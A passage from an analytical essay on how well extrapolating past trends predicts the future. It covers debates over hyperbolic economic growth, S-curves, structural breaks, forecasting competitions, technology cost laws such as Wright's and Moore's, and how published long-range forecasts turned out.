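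Garfinkel fitted the growth rate to a power of population using only the data up to 1700. The estimated exponent, B, was between about −0.2 and 0.5, where zero means ordinary exponential growth. He concluded that a one-off rise in growth around the Industrial Revolution explains the evidence at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend does. In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman objects that Garfinkel mostly tests whether B equals 1, although any value above zero leads to infinity in finite time. The interval includes such values, so the early data don't rule out hyperbolic growth either.

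Christiano defended continuous acceleration partly because it is simpler. A model with three growth modes has more adjustable numbers, so it should fit the past better even if it is wrong. He also argued that growth kept speeding up after 1500, the only period with fairly good data, and that three clean exponentials fit that period badly. Garfinkel replied that the figures are rough until quite recently, and that the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas distorted the early part of the period because these crops let the Old World feed many more people, which was an unusual event. He also thought that farming and industrial economies differ in too many ways, such as in their energy sources and use of organised research, for a single equation to cover both. Christiano answered that a long list of differences is a reason to expect gradual change, unless something made them all shift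 together.

Roodman considers it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes. When he fitted his model to data up to 1700, it gave only about a 10% chance that output would be as high as it was in 1820, which is a mild surprise. But he doubts that episodic acceleration makes an explosion less likely. If each growth mode is a hundred times as fast as the one before and continues for a similar number of doublings, further modes would follow one another within days, and output would also reach infinity at a finite date.

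A sudden take-off does not prove that the underlying process changed. In one of Roodman's simulations, an economy with four inputs hardly changes for a very long time and then grows explosively around 1800, although its equations stay the same. If three of the inputs start 0.3% lower, the economy stays poor forever. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) also reproduces, in a single model, thousands of years of nearly constant living standards followed by a rapid rise within two centuries.

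Step 3 is therefore better supported than either account of why growth sped up. Garfinkel and Christiano both accept that growth rose sharply in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. By Kremer's figures, population would double in about 950 years at the average growth rate between AD 1 and 1600, and in about 35 years at the rate of the 1960s. Anyone in 1600 who had treated the earlier rate as the maximum would have been wrong, whether a new process or an old feedback loop caused the change. Christiano thought the history of growth supported only "maybe, maybe not" on whether another acceleration is coming soon. He still considered that an important change from assuming that the future will be like the recent past, and a reason to look at what is happening in technology.

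## Why a past rate can mislead

An extrapolation made in 1600 would have predicted far too little growth, while the 1960 population forecast predicted far too much. Extrapolations fail for several reasons, and a forecaster can prepare for some of them better than for others.

### Growth that levels off

A logistic curve is S-shaped. It starts like exponential growth and levels off at a ceiling. If x is the current level, K is the ceiling and r is the growth rate at the very start, then

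growth rate = r × (1 − x/K)

At 1% of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 99% of r, and at 10% it is still 90%. An exponential curve with the same start would by then be 1/(1 − 0.1) = 1.11 times as high, a difference of about 11%. Curves with very different ceilings therefore look alike at first. Each row below is a later moment:

| Exponential curve | Logistic, ceiling 10,000 | Logistic, ceiling 100,000 |
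|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 909 | 990 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 9,091 |
| 100,000 | 9,091 | 50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 9,901 | 90,909 |

In the first row, the two logistic curves differ by only 9%, although one ceiling is ten times the other. A 10% measurement error or a slightly wrong estimate of r would hide the difference.

The Douglas DC-3 carried passengers at about 300 km/h in 1936, and the Boeing 707 carried them at about 900 km/h in 1958. Airliners' cruising speed had tripled in 22 years, growing by about 5% a year. At that rate, airliners in 2026 would fly at about 27,000 km/h, nearly fast enough to orbit the Earth. Adding the same number of km/h each year instead gives 2,750 km/h, which is still three times the actual speed of about 900 km/h.

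Air resistance rises steeply near the speed of sound, so flying faster burns more fuel than most passengers will pay for. Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, so the limit on airliner speed was economic rather than physical. Nobody could have predicted that limit from airliner speeds up to 1958 alone, but an engineer who knew about drag and fuel prices had good reason to expect it.

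Fitting an S-curve instead of an exponential doesn't solve the problem. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) finds that such curves often fit past data well but forecast poorly, unless the data run from before the inflection point, where growth is fastest, to after it. On a logistic curve, the inflection point is at half the ceiling, so a forecaster has to wait until half the growth is over.

S-curves can also make forecasters expect too little growth. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, reports that fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as they can, and so advises choosing the fit with the highest ceiling. The survey also plots the early spread of COVID-19 in America as two logistic steps between March and July 2020. A forecaster who estimated the first ceiling correctly would still have missed the second rise.

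### A change in the process

A past rate can mislead when there is a structural break, meaning that the process generating the series changes and the old pattern no longer holds. The step from genetic to cultural evolution is an example. A change in speed alone need not be a structural break, since airliners obey the same physics at 300 km/h and 900 km/h.

Smaller breaks happen all the time in economics. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011), in *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks*, give the example of how much money people in Britain chose to hold. The amount depended in a regular way on prices, incomes and the interest people gave up by not investing the money. Then the Banking Act of 1984 legalised interest on current accounts, and holding money suddenly cost much less. A forecaster with perfect data on prices and incomes would have missed the change, because a new law caused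 it.

Castle and colleagues distinguish the information that explains the ordinary ups and downs of a series from the information that explains why the series breaks. The second kind can come from politics, technology, geology or war, and even a long record of the series may contain none of it.

### Trends that people notice

People usually extrapolate trends that stand out, and a trend can stand out partly by luck. Suppose 1,000 quantities all have the same long-run growth rate of 2% a year, but chance makes their growth rates in any one decade vary with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The fastest will typically grow about 5.2% a year in that decade, but the best forecast for its next decade is still 2%. If half of the variation between quantities were lasting and half were luck, the best forecast would be about 3.6%.

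Fast growth can also be real but temporary. Sharov and Gordon (2013) point out in *Life Before Earth* that people move money towards industries that seem to be holding back the rest. Technologies that double every year or so, as DNA sequencing speed and disc capacity did at the time, are therefore the ones receiving unusual effort. Sharov and Gordon prefer broader measures for civilisation as a whole. The number of scientific publications doubled every 15 years between 1900 and 1960, and the number of patents doubled about every 25.

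But broad measures involve choices too. To estimate how fast human social information grew, Sharov and Gordon count Chinese characters, which increased from about 2,500 to about 47,000 over the past 3,200 years or so. The count therefore doubled roughly every 750 years (they give 825). Most of the 47,000 are rare or obsolete, and an educated reader today knows perhaps 4,000. Using that figure for the present instead gives a doubling time of about 4,700 years.

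The choice of period matters as much. Airliners sped up by 5% a year from 1936 to 1958 and hardly at all from 1958 to 2026, which averages about 1.2% a year over the whole period. Even when the trend doesn't change, the measured rate can depend on the length of the interval, as it does for arrowheads.

### When people respond to the trend

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that statistical relationships in an economy depend on how people make decisions, and that people decide differently when policy changes. An old relationship may therefore stop holding once a government relies on it. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

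His main example was the link between inflation and unemployment. *what did lucas and sargent mean* (2015) quotes Lucas and his colleague Thomas Sargent on a prediction from 1970, when the leading economic models implied that steady inflation of 4% would go with unemployment below 4%. Many economists recommended aiming for that. In 1975, American inflation and unemployment were both above 8%.

A simple equation with invented numbers shows how the link could disappear:

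unemployment = 5.5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

If people expect no inflation, 4% inflation surprises them. Prices rise faster than wages, employers hire more workers, and unemployment falls to 3.5%. After some years, workers expect 4% and ask for raises to match, so unemployment returns to 5.5%. The equation still holds, but a forecaster who had plotted only unemployment against inflation would think the pattern had broken.

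According to Sergi, the Keynesian economists whose models Lucas was attacking replied that the relationships in those models had stayed stable through the 1970s, and they thought it simpler to add supply shocks to the models. Oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, which makes it hard to test Lucas's explanation against that decade. The prediction of 1970 failed whichever side is right. Forecasters might have anticipated the cause Lucas proposed, workers' response to steady inflation, but predicting the oil shock required knowledge of Middle Eastern politics.

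Responses can also keep a trend going. Chip companies planned their products around the expected doubling of transistor density, which helped bring it about. A forecast can also lead people to prevent what it predicts, as the 1960 population forecasters hoped theirs would. Castle and colleagues compare this to repairing a car's brakes after being warned of an accident. If the car later stops safely in an emergency, that doesn't mean the warning was wrong.

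### Life older than the Earth

Sharov and Gordon also extended a trend backwards. They measured genetic complexity by the length of an organism's functional DNA, leaving out repeats, and plotted it for major groups of organisms against when each group first appeared. On a logarithmic scale the points lay close to a straight line, with complexity doubling about every 376 million years. They continued the line back to a single pair of DNA letters and reached a date 9.7 billion years ago, give or take 2.5 billion, although the Earth is only about 4.5 billion years old.

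They accept the date and think life began elsewhere, took billions of years to become as complex as bacteria, and reached the young Earth as frozen spores in debris from an older star system. They argue that early life's complexity could not have grown much faster than the line implies and probably grew more slowly, because each new function takes long trial and error and the earliest life had no accurate way to copy long molecules. They also predict that any life on Mars or on the moons of Jupiter and Saturn will have the same kinds of DNA and RNA as ours, which could be tested.

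On the other reading, the impossible-looking date is evidence that the rate was not constant. Some biologists have suggested that the first organisms evolved unusually fast because they had no competitors. A simple bacterium has about 500,000 DNA letters, which is about 19 doublings from a single letter. For those doublings to fit into the first 500 million years after the Earth cooled, complexity would have had to double about every 26 million years, about 14 times as fast as the fitted rate.

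The second reading seems more plausible, partly because Sharov and Gordon accept that the rate changed much more later. By their figures, brain size in the human line doubled about every three million years, and the complexity of civilisation now doubles about every 20 years, nearly 20 million times as fast as the genome. They attribute these accelerations to new ways of storing and processing information. But accurate copying of genetic molecules was also a new way of storing information, and it arose in the part of the line for which they have no data. It is hard to know whether evolution before then was faster or slower than the line implies, so the constant rate has the least support in the period that matters most to the argument.

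The same method does better with science. Sharov and Gordon extend the growth in scientific publications back from the twentieth century and get a starting date of 1710. The first scientific journals appeared in 1665, so the estimate is only about 45 years off. Scientists were writing papers for other scientists throughout that period, whereas nobody knows whether the first self-copying molecules evolved in anything like the way animals do.

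A trend can continue while something more important changes. Measured by length of functional DNA, for example, a human is no more complex than a mouse. An observer who extrapolated the trend in this length could have forecast the human figure quite well without foreseeing writing, cities or aircraft.

### Many continuations fit the same data

These cases are examples of a problem David Hume raised in the eighteenth century, when he asked what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. Logic alone can't justify it, because we can suppose without contradiction that nature will change. Appealing to experience is circular, because it assumes that past experience is a good guide to the future.

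Even if the future resembles the past, we still have to decide in what respect. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point in 1955 with an invented word, "grue". An object is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But the second implies that emeralds first examined after that date will be blue.

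Goodman argued that "grue" seems artificial, because its definition mentions a date, only if we start with "green" and "blue". If we start instead with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", which swaps green and blue, then the definition of "green" needs a date, because a green thing is grue if examined before that date and bleen otherwise. He proposed that we prefer terms that people have often used in successful predictions. This works well for emeralds, but it offers little help with a process that nobody has observed before.

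Growth forecasts have this problem even without invented words, because an exponential curve and many logistic curves fit the same early data. To choose between them, a forecaster needs a reason to think the process will persist. A bank deposit with a guaranteed 3% interest rate will grow as it did last year because a contract requires it, but no such guarantee applied to the speeds of 1936 to 1958.

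### Why it is hard to do better

The economists Michael Clements and David Hendry argue that structural breaks are the main source of forecast failure. It is tempting to conclude that forecasters should stop extrapolating and predict the breaks. Castle and colleagues, who set out to do that, list six things that success requires:

1. The break is predictable.
2. Information relevant to predicting it exists.
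3. That information is available when the forecaster needs it.
4. The forecasting model uses it.
5. The forecaster has a workable way to choose that model.
6. The resulting forecasts are accurate enough to be useful.

They illustrate the list with the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004. Nobody had the information to predict the undersea earthquake that caused it. Once the wave had started, its arrival on distant coasts was predictable in principle, but the Indian Ocean had no warning system like the one in the Pacific. They admit they have no clear example of anyone forecasting a break in economics.

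A break can also be predictable for one observer and not another. When James Cook approached New Zealand in 1769, a Maori watching from the shore had no way to foresee the change his arrival would bring, but someone on the Moon with a good telescope could have seen the ship coming. Likewise, people who had only the record of genetic evolution to go on had no way to foresee the break that came with cultural evolution.

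Knowing only that breaks happen may not change the central forecast. Suppose an economy grows by 2% a year, and each year there is a 1% chance of a break, after which growth is permanently 0% or 4%, with equal odds. The chance of a break within 50 years is about 40%, but 2% is still the most likely growth rate and the average of the possible rates. The range of outcomes is wider, though. Output grows 2.7-fold in 50 years without a break, but if a break comes at the start, it either stays the same or grows sevenfold. To change the central forecast, the forecaster needs evidence that one kind of break is more likely than the other.

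Forecasters can at least recover quickly after a break if they extrapolate from the latest value rather than a long average. Suppose unemployment has long fluctuated around 5% and then settles at 8%. A model that always predicts a return to 5% will be wrong by three points every year, while a forecaster who repeats the latest figure will be wrong once. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility made the first kind of error. Productivity growth nearly stopped in the late 2000s, but the office kept forecasting a return to the older trend and was badly wrong for some 15 years.

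### How people misjudge exponential growth

Another defence of formal extrapolation is that unaided judgement is often worse. In 1975, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index whose values over five successive years were 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to estimate its value five years later. Continuing the pattern gives about 22,000, but 90% of the participants gave less than half that.

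*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* reports that people seemed to reach such answers by correctly multiplying by a constant factor, but one that was far too small because they took account of less than a fifth of the exponent. In the pollution example, the true factor is e, or 2.72 a year. Someone who used a fifth of the exponent would multiply by e^0.2, or 1.22 a year, and get from 148 to only about 400 after five years. Showing people more of the series did not help. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* found that people did considerably better when the numbers fell instead of rising.

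In these experiments, any answer below the exponential curve counts as a mistake, which is questionable. Pollution can't multiply by 2.72 every year for long, so someone who expected its growth to slow may have been considering limits rather than miscalculating.

That excuse doesn't apply to a later experiment, which was about past growth. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days in March 2020. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so their estimates rose almost in a straight line. On average, they underestimated the growth by 45.7%.

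The way exponential growth is presented strongly affects how much people underestimate it. *Intuition and exponential growth* compared two descriptions of the same fast-spreading disease, for which the correct answer was about a million cases. When participants read that cases grew by 26% a day, 90% guessed too low, and the median guess was 15,000. When they read that cases doubled every three days, 67% guessed too low, and the median guess was 256,000. The scale of a graph also matters. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, people underestimated most on an ordinary scale and came close to the right value on a logarithmic one, where exponential growth is a straight line.

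The same bias may lead people to expect only as much change in the next fifty years as in the last fifty. A quantity that keeps growing by 2% a year will increase 2.7 times as much over the next fifty years as it did over the last fifty.

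## Trend rules tested on past data

Formal extrapolation can beat unaided guesses about growth and still be too inaccurate to use. Forecasters can check its accuracy with hindcasts, as Hanson did for world output. For example, a researcher who has a product's prices from 1960 to 2000 hides those after 1970, fits the rule to the rest and forecasts each year up to 2000. She then reveals the 1971 price, fits the rule again and makes 29 more forecasts. If she repeats this until only the 2000 price is hidden, she has 465 forecasts for one product to compare with the actual prices.

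The scores mean little without a baseline. World population grows by slightly less than 1% a year, so repeating this year's figure as next year's forecast is about 99% accurate. A population model has to do better than that to be worth building. Forecasters therefore often divide a model's average error by the average error of a "no change" forecast. If the model misses by 6% on average and the no-change forecast misses by 8%, the ratio is 0.75, so the model's average error is a quarter smaller. For a quantity that grows steadily, the no-change forecast becomes too easy to beat over long horizons. A forecast that assumes a constant growth rate is then a fairer baseline, and it did better than the 1960 population curve.

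### Simple methods against complex ones

The largest tests of this kind are the competitions that the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has organised since 1982. The organisers hold back the last part of each time series, then score contestants' forecasts of it.

| Competition | Number of series | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| M3 (2000) | 3,003 | Simple methods did as well as complex ones or better |
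| M4 (2018) | 100,000 | A hybrid of a simple method and a neural network won |
| M5 (2020) | 42,840 | Machine learning won clearly |

The Theta method, which looked complicated when it appeared, was one of the most accurate entries in M3, a contest of 3,003 series. In 2003, Rob Hyndman and Baki Billah showed that it amounts to exponential smoothing, a weighted average of past values in which recent ones count most, plus a projected trend half as steep as a straight line fitted to the past data.

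In the M4 forecasting competition, six entries relied on machine learning alone, and five of them did worse than a no-change forecast adjusted for the season. The winner, Slawek Smyl of Uber, combined exponential smoothing, applied to each series separately, with a neural network trained on many series at once. Two years later, entrants in M5 forecast daily sales of Walmart products over the next 28 days. The winning entry used machine learning and had an error more than 20% below that of the best simple benchmark, but only about one team in thirteen beat that benchmark.

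Complex methods caught up with simple ones partly because the data changed. The M5 series were sales of related products in the same ten shops, so a program could use one product's sales to help forecast another's. Contestants also had data on prices and holidays. Someone forecasting the growth of the world economy has one short series and nothing comparable to learn from, which is closer to the conditions in which simple methods did about as well as complex ones. The competitions also provide little evidence about long-range forecasts, since the longest horizon in M3 and M4 was six years.

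### Trends that fade

An ordinary trend forecast adds the same amount at every step. A damped trend, which Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie proposed in 1985, assumes that the past rate will fade:

forecast after h steps = current level + b × (φ + φ² + … + φʰ)

Here b is the current trend per step, and φ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the trend fades. In the earlier series 100, 110, 121, b is 11. If φ is 0.9, the forecast is about 185 after ten steps and 219 after fifty, and it never passes 220. The undamped trend reaches 671 after fifty steps.

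M4 included both versions among its benchmarks. Its organisers measured the error as a percentage of the average of the forecast and the outcome:

| Method in M4 | Average error |
|---|---|
| Undamped trend | 13.8% |
| No change, adjusted for the season | 13.6% |
| Damped trend | 12.7% |
| Theta | 12.3% |
| Winning hybrid | 11.4% |

On this measure, extending the trend at full strength was slightly worse than ignoring it, while damping it cut the error by about 8%. The undamped trend beat a forecast of no change on the competition's other main measure, but the damped trend was better on both.

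Damping probably helps because part of any measured trend is luck, which will not repeat, and because many kinds of growth level off. For the cruising speed of airliners after 1958, a damped trend with φ at 0.9 would have levelled off at about 1,145 km/h. That is still too high, but much closer to the actual speed than the undamped trend's 2,750 km/h.

### Cost that falls with time or with output

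Most series in these competitions describe business and the economy over short periods. Technology is more relevant to how fast the world can change in the future, and researchers have tested forecasting rules on technology data from longer periods. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared six proposed laws. They collected the inflation-adjusted cost and the production of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each.

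The two most important laws are Moore's and Wright's. Under Moore's law, in the general form tested, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Under Wright's law, from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft, cost falls by a fixed percentage every time cumulative output doubles, perhaps because people learn by making things. Goddard's law uses annual output instead of cumulative output, on the theory that large factories are cheaper to run. The other three were Wright's law with a one-year delay, a mixture of Wright and Goddard, and a mixture of Wright and Moore.

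Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law was less accurate at short horizons, and the mixture of Wright's and Goddard's laws was less accurate at long ones. The mixture of Wright's and Moore's laws fitted the past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. Its extra flexibility had let it fit chance variation in the past data, which only a hindcast would reveal. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

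Nagy and his colleagues measured forecast error as the logarithm of the ratio between forecast and outcome, and found that its square root rose by about 0.025 for each year of the forecast horizon. If the square root starts at 0.2, it reaches 0.45 after ten years and 0.7 after twenty, so the error itself grows fivefold in the first decade and another 2.4-fold in the second. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that household solar power would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two (3 to 12 cents), and 2 cents in 2030, with an expected error of a factor of about five (0.4 to 11 cents).

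Wright's and Moore's laws performed almost equally well because output usually grew exponentially. Suppose cost falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, and output doubles every three years. Cost then falls by 20% every three years, or about 7% a year, which fits the constant yearly fall that Moore's law predicts. The two laws give different predictions only when the growth rate of output changes. If output starts doubling every six years, Wright's law predicts a fall of less than 4% a year, while Moore's law still predicts 7%.

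Such cases are rare in the data. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, repeated the comparison with 51 technologies and a different statistical model, and again found Wright's law only slightly ahead. They point out that cumulative output is a running total, which smooths out even large swings in production. For magnesium, the standard deviation of yearly growth was 63 percentage points for production but 21 for cumulative production. The test also supplied Wright's law with the actual future output, which a real forecaster would not have.

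The laws have different implications for policy, because making more of something causes it to get cheaper only under Wright's law. A correlation between production and price can't show whether this happens, since a lower price also leads people to buy more. In 2022, Lafond and two colleagues studied American military production in the Second World War, when the war rather than price determined demand. They attributed the fall in costs roughly equally to experience and to the passage of time.

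Wright's law also does not specify whose output to count. Suppose a firm has made 10 machines of its own design, out of 1,000 machines of all designs. Making 10 more doubles experience with that design but raises total experience by only 1%. If cost falls by 20% per doubling, the next machine will be 20% cheaper if only the firm's design counts, but 0.3% cheaper if all designs count. *The structure of technological learning* finds that such choices produce materially different forecasts for equipment that makes hydrogen from water, even with the same learning rate.

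### Why error grows faster than the horizon

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) asked how large an error to expect from a trend forecast. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, which means that it changes each year by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. To forecast t years ahead, they averaged the last m yearly changes, multiplied that average by t, and added the result to the latest log cost.

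Such a forecast can go wrong partly because new shocks will arrive in each of the t years. If the shocks are independent and each has variance K², their sum has variance tK².

The forecaster also doesn't know the true drift, only the average of m noisy changes. The variance of that average is K²/m. The forecast multiplies the average by t, so any mistake in it grows t times as large, and its variance grows t² times as large, to t²K²/m. Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add:

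expected squared error = K² × (t + t²/m)

With m = 5, and with errors counted in units of K², this gives:

| Horizon in years | From new shocks (t) | From the estimated drift (t²/5) | Total | Typical error, one year = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 5 |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 100 | 9.1 |

The typical error is the square root of the total, so at ten years it is √(30/1.2) = 5 times the error at one year. Future surprises and ignorance of the true rate contribute equally to the total when the horizon is as long as the record. At longer horizons, ignorance of the true rate contributes more, and a longer record helps most. With 16 yearly changes instead of five, the ten-year error would be about a quarter smaller.

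The same reasoning shows when a trend is worth using. A no-change forecast is exposed to the same new shocks but ignores the drift, so its squared error is tK² plus t² times the square of the drift. The trend forecast is better only if the drift is larger than K/√m. In the data of Lafond and colleagues, the cost of solar modules fell by about 12% a year, with shocks of about 15%. With five changes to learn from, the threshold is 6.8%, so the trend forecast is much better. Aluminium had shocks of 4.4% and a threshold of 2%, but got only about 1.5% cheaper a year. A forecaster with five years of aluminium prices would therefore have done better to assume no change, though with sixteen years, following the trend would have been slightly better.

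Farmer and Lafond checked the formula with 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, at horizons of up to 20 years. Errors grew with the horizon much as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Shocks tended to persist, so a year of unusually fast progress was often followed by another. They added a parameter for this persistence, and setting it to 0.63 matched the errors at nearly all 20 horizons. At that value, the typical error at ten years is about 6.6 times the error at one year. They chose 0.63 to produce the match, however, which makes the match less impressive. Averaging estimates from the individual technologies gave only about 0.25.

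They also found that fast trends are less certain than slow ones. On average, K was about 2 percentage points plus three quarters of the yearly improvement. For a forecast based on five changes, the simple formula gives a typical ten-year error of a factor of 1.7 if the technology improves by 10% a year, and about 9 if it improves by 50% a year.

At the longer horizons, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, which suggests that some of these trends faded too. But forecasts with heavy damping would have greatly underestimated progress in the fastest technologies. Transistor prices fell by a factor of roughly 100 million over 37 years. A damped trend with φ at 0.9, applied to the logarithm of the price, would have predicted a fall by a factor of about 80. Fitting φ to the data would have given a value nearer 1, but only if the early years already showed how persistent the trend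 was.

### Trend models against energy experts

Technology forecasters who don't use a trend rule usually ask experts, who may know about a new factory or a coming shortage that past prices don't reflect. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared the two methods for six energy technologies. They took experts' forecasts from earlier years, produced forecasts from the same years with versions of Wright's and Moore's laws, and checked both against costs in 2019.

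The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did, and according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, their central forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies. But both methods overestimated costs for five of the six. The researchers warn against generalising from a few related technologies over ten years at most. Energy policy changed a great deal in that decade and may have pushed all six costs down together, so the test contains fewer than six independent cases.

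The experts' ranges were a large part of the problem. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, report that reviews often find such forecasts seriously overconfident, with outcomes falling outside the stated range too often. Experts seem to do better when asked about a technology's characteristics. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 study by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts how complex a technology's design was and how much each installation had to be customised. They then used the record of other technologies to convert the answers into learning rates. For onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100%.

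Official projections for solar power were further off than either. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, gathered 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. They came from nine teams whose models inform climate policy. The average was 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. The actual fall was 15% a year. Compounded over the decade, with the long-run trend in solar costs of about 10% a year for comparison, these rates give:

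| Forecast | Fall per year | Cost in 2020 (2010 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0% | 100 |
| Average projection | 2.6% | 77 |
| Upper limit of the projections | 6% | 54 |
| Long-run trend | 10% | 35 |
| Actual | 15% | 20 |

The average projection was much closer to no change than to the trend, and even the trend underestimated the change. The modellers had reasons for their caution. Many of their models calculate the cheapest mix of energy sources as if the future were fully known, so a rapidly falling cost would make them add solar plants faster than anyone could build them. To prevent this, modellers capped the speed of construction and set minimum costs, but actual costs repeatedly fell below those minimums. The teams called their results projections rather than forecasts, but governments had little else to plan with.

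The International Energy Agency made a similar error in 2009, when it projected that the world would have 244 gigawatts of solar capacity by 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016 and had more than 1,800 gigawatts by the end of 2024. The International Renewable Energy Agency put the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants at 4.3 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024, about 90% less than in 2010 and about the same as in 2023. *Clean technology cost projections* cites recent studies that find many projections are still too pessimistic about solar power and batteries.

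Extrapolating the past growth of solar production, by contrast, has proved too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond noted that, by simple extrapolation, solar would supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. In 2024 it supplied about 7% of the world's electricity, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use, so the extrapolated figure will be far too high. They gave no error estimates and warned that production is more likely than cost to depart from an exponential path. They compared the extrapolation with an official scenario in which solar panels generate 16% of electricity in 2050, a share that now looks too low.

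Experts are sometimes too optimistic about new technology. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

### Technologies missing from the data

These hindcasts may make trend rules look more accurate than they are, because they may leave out technologies whose progress stalled. Suppose 100 new technologies all get cheaper for five years, and then 50 of them stall. If the makers of those 50 go out of business, nobody publishes a long series of their costs. A researcher who later collects every long series will find that every five-year trend continued, although only half of them did.

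Selection probably affected the data. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of cost and production figures without gaps. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that their database comes from published experience curves rather than a representative sample, which limits how far their results apply. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil, maize, sugar and nuclear power. They judged improvement over the whole record, so they chose technologies using information that a forecaster at the time would not have had.

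In response, they removed a random half of the 53 technologies and found that errors grew with the forecast horizon in the same way. This shows that the result doesn't depend on a few unusual cases, but a random half of a biased sample has the same bias. They also argue that their data are crude, since a television of 1970 and one of 1950 are hardly the same product, and that better data would make the forecasts more accurate. This answers complaints about measurement well, but the sample still leaves out the technologies that failed.

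A better defence is that the formula covers less than the objection assumes. It is meant for technologies that are already improving, and it includes the errors from those whose trend broke during the record. If such breaks had been common, older data would have made the forecasts worse, but errors kept shrinking as the record used for each forecast grew from 4 yearly changes to 16.

The data may miss an important break in the trends. Of the 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals, and many of those series end around 1972 because they come from a Boston Consulting Group book published that year. The oil shock came soon afterwards, and oil is the raw material for most plastics. The hindcasts for polystyrene or vinyl chloride might have been much less accurate if the book had come out in 1976.

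Way and colleagues write that the inflation-adjusted cost of the vast majority of technologies has stayed roughly constant, and they forecast fossil fuel prices with a different model, in which prices drift back towards a long-run average. For those technologies, no change is a good forecast. A forecaster therefore has to decide which kind of technology she is looking at before she can choose a rule, which is difficult when she has only a few years of falling costs to go on.

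## Published long-range forecasts and how they turned out

Published forecasts are a fairer test than hindcasts of how much past change helps predict the future. Researchers choosing data series for a hindcast can leave out technologies that stalled, but forecasters don't know in advance which ones will. Published forecasts are also harder to score, because many are written in words rather than numbers.

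### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*, one of the best-known works of professional futurism. It lists 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002) reported how a panel of experts rated the list after the century ended, in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*

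Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reports how eight panellists separately rated each of 100 forecasts on a scale from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). A forecast passed if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 passed. The best-rated forecasts included the pervasive use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation for months or years and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

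Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with about half or fewer in every other field. He thinks this is because computing and communication equipment was already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, and anyone could see it. He also suggests that Moore's law may have made this field more predictable than the others.

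This is some of the best evidence that past rates of change can help with forecasts over as long as 33 years. But a visible trend can't fully explain why some fields did better, because aircraft had also been getting faster for decades by 1967, and no more than half of the aerospace forecasts were right. Albright also knew which trends had lasted when he looked for an explanation, whereas Kahn and Wiener had to guess which ones would.

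They were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list, which Muehlhauser takes to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive on time. His evidence is that they gave a second list of 25 "less likely" possibilities chances of 17 to 83% (odds of 1 to 5 up to 5 to 1), so the first hundred must have had chances above 83%. When untrained people say they are 90% sure of their answers to fairly hard general knowledge questions, they tend to be right 70 to 80% of the time, so 45% is unusually bad.

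### Scoring forecasts by the hundred

One book's forecasts can turn out well or badly by luck, so other researchers have pooled forecasts from many sources. Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested whether nine attributes of a forecast affected its accuracy. Only two had a statistically significant effect. Forecasts made with quantitative methods were more accurate than those made with qualitative methods, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones.

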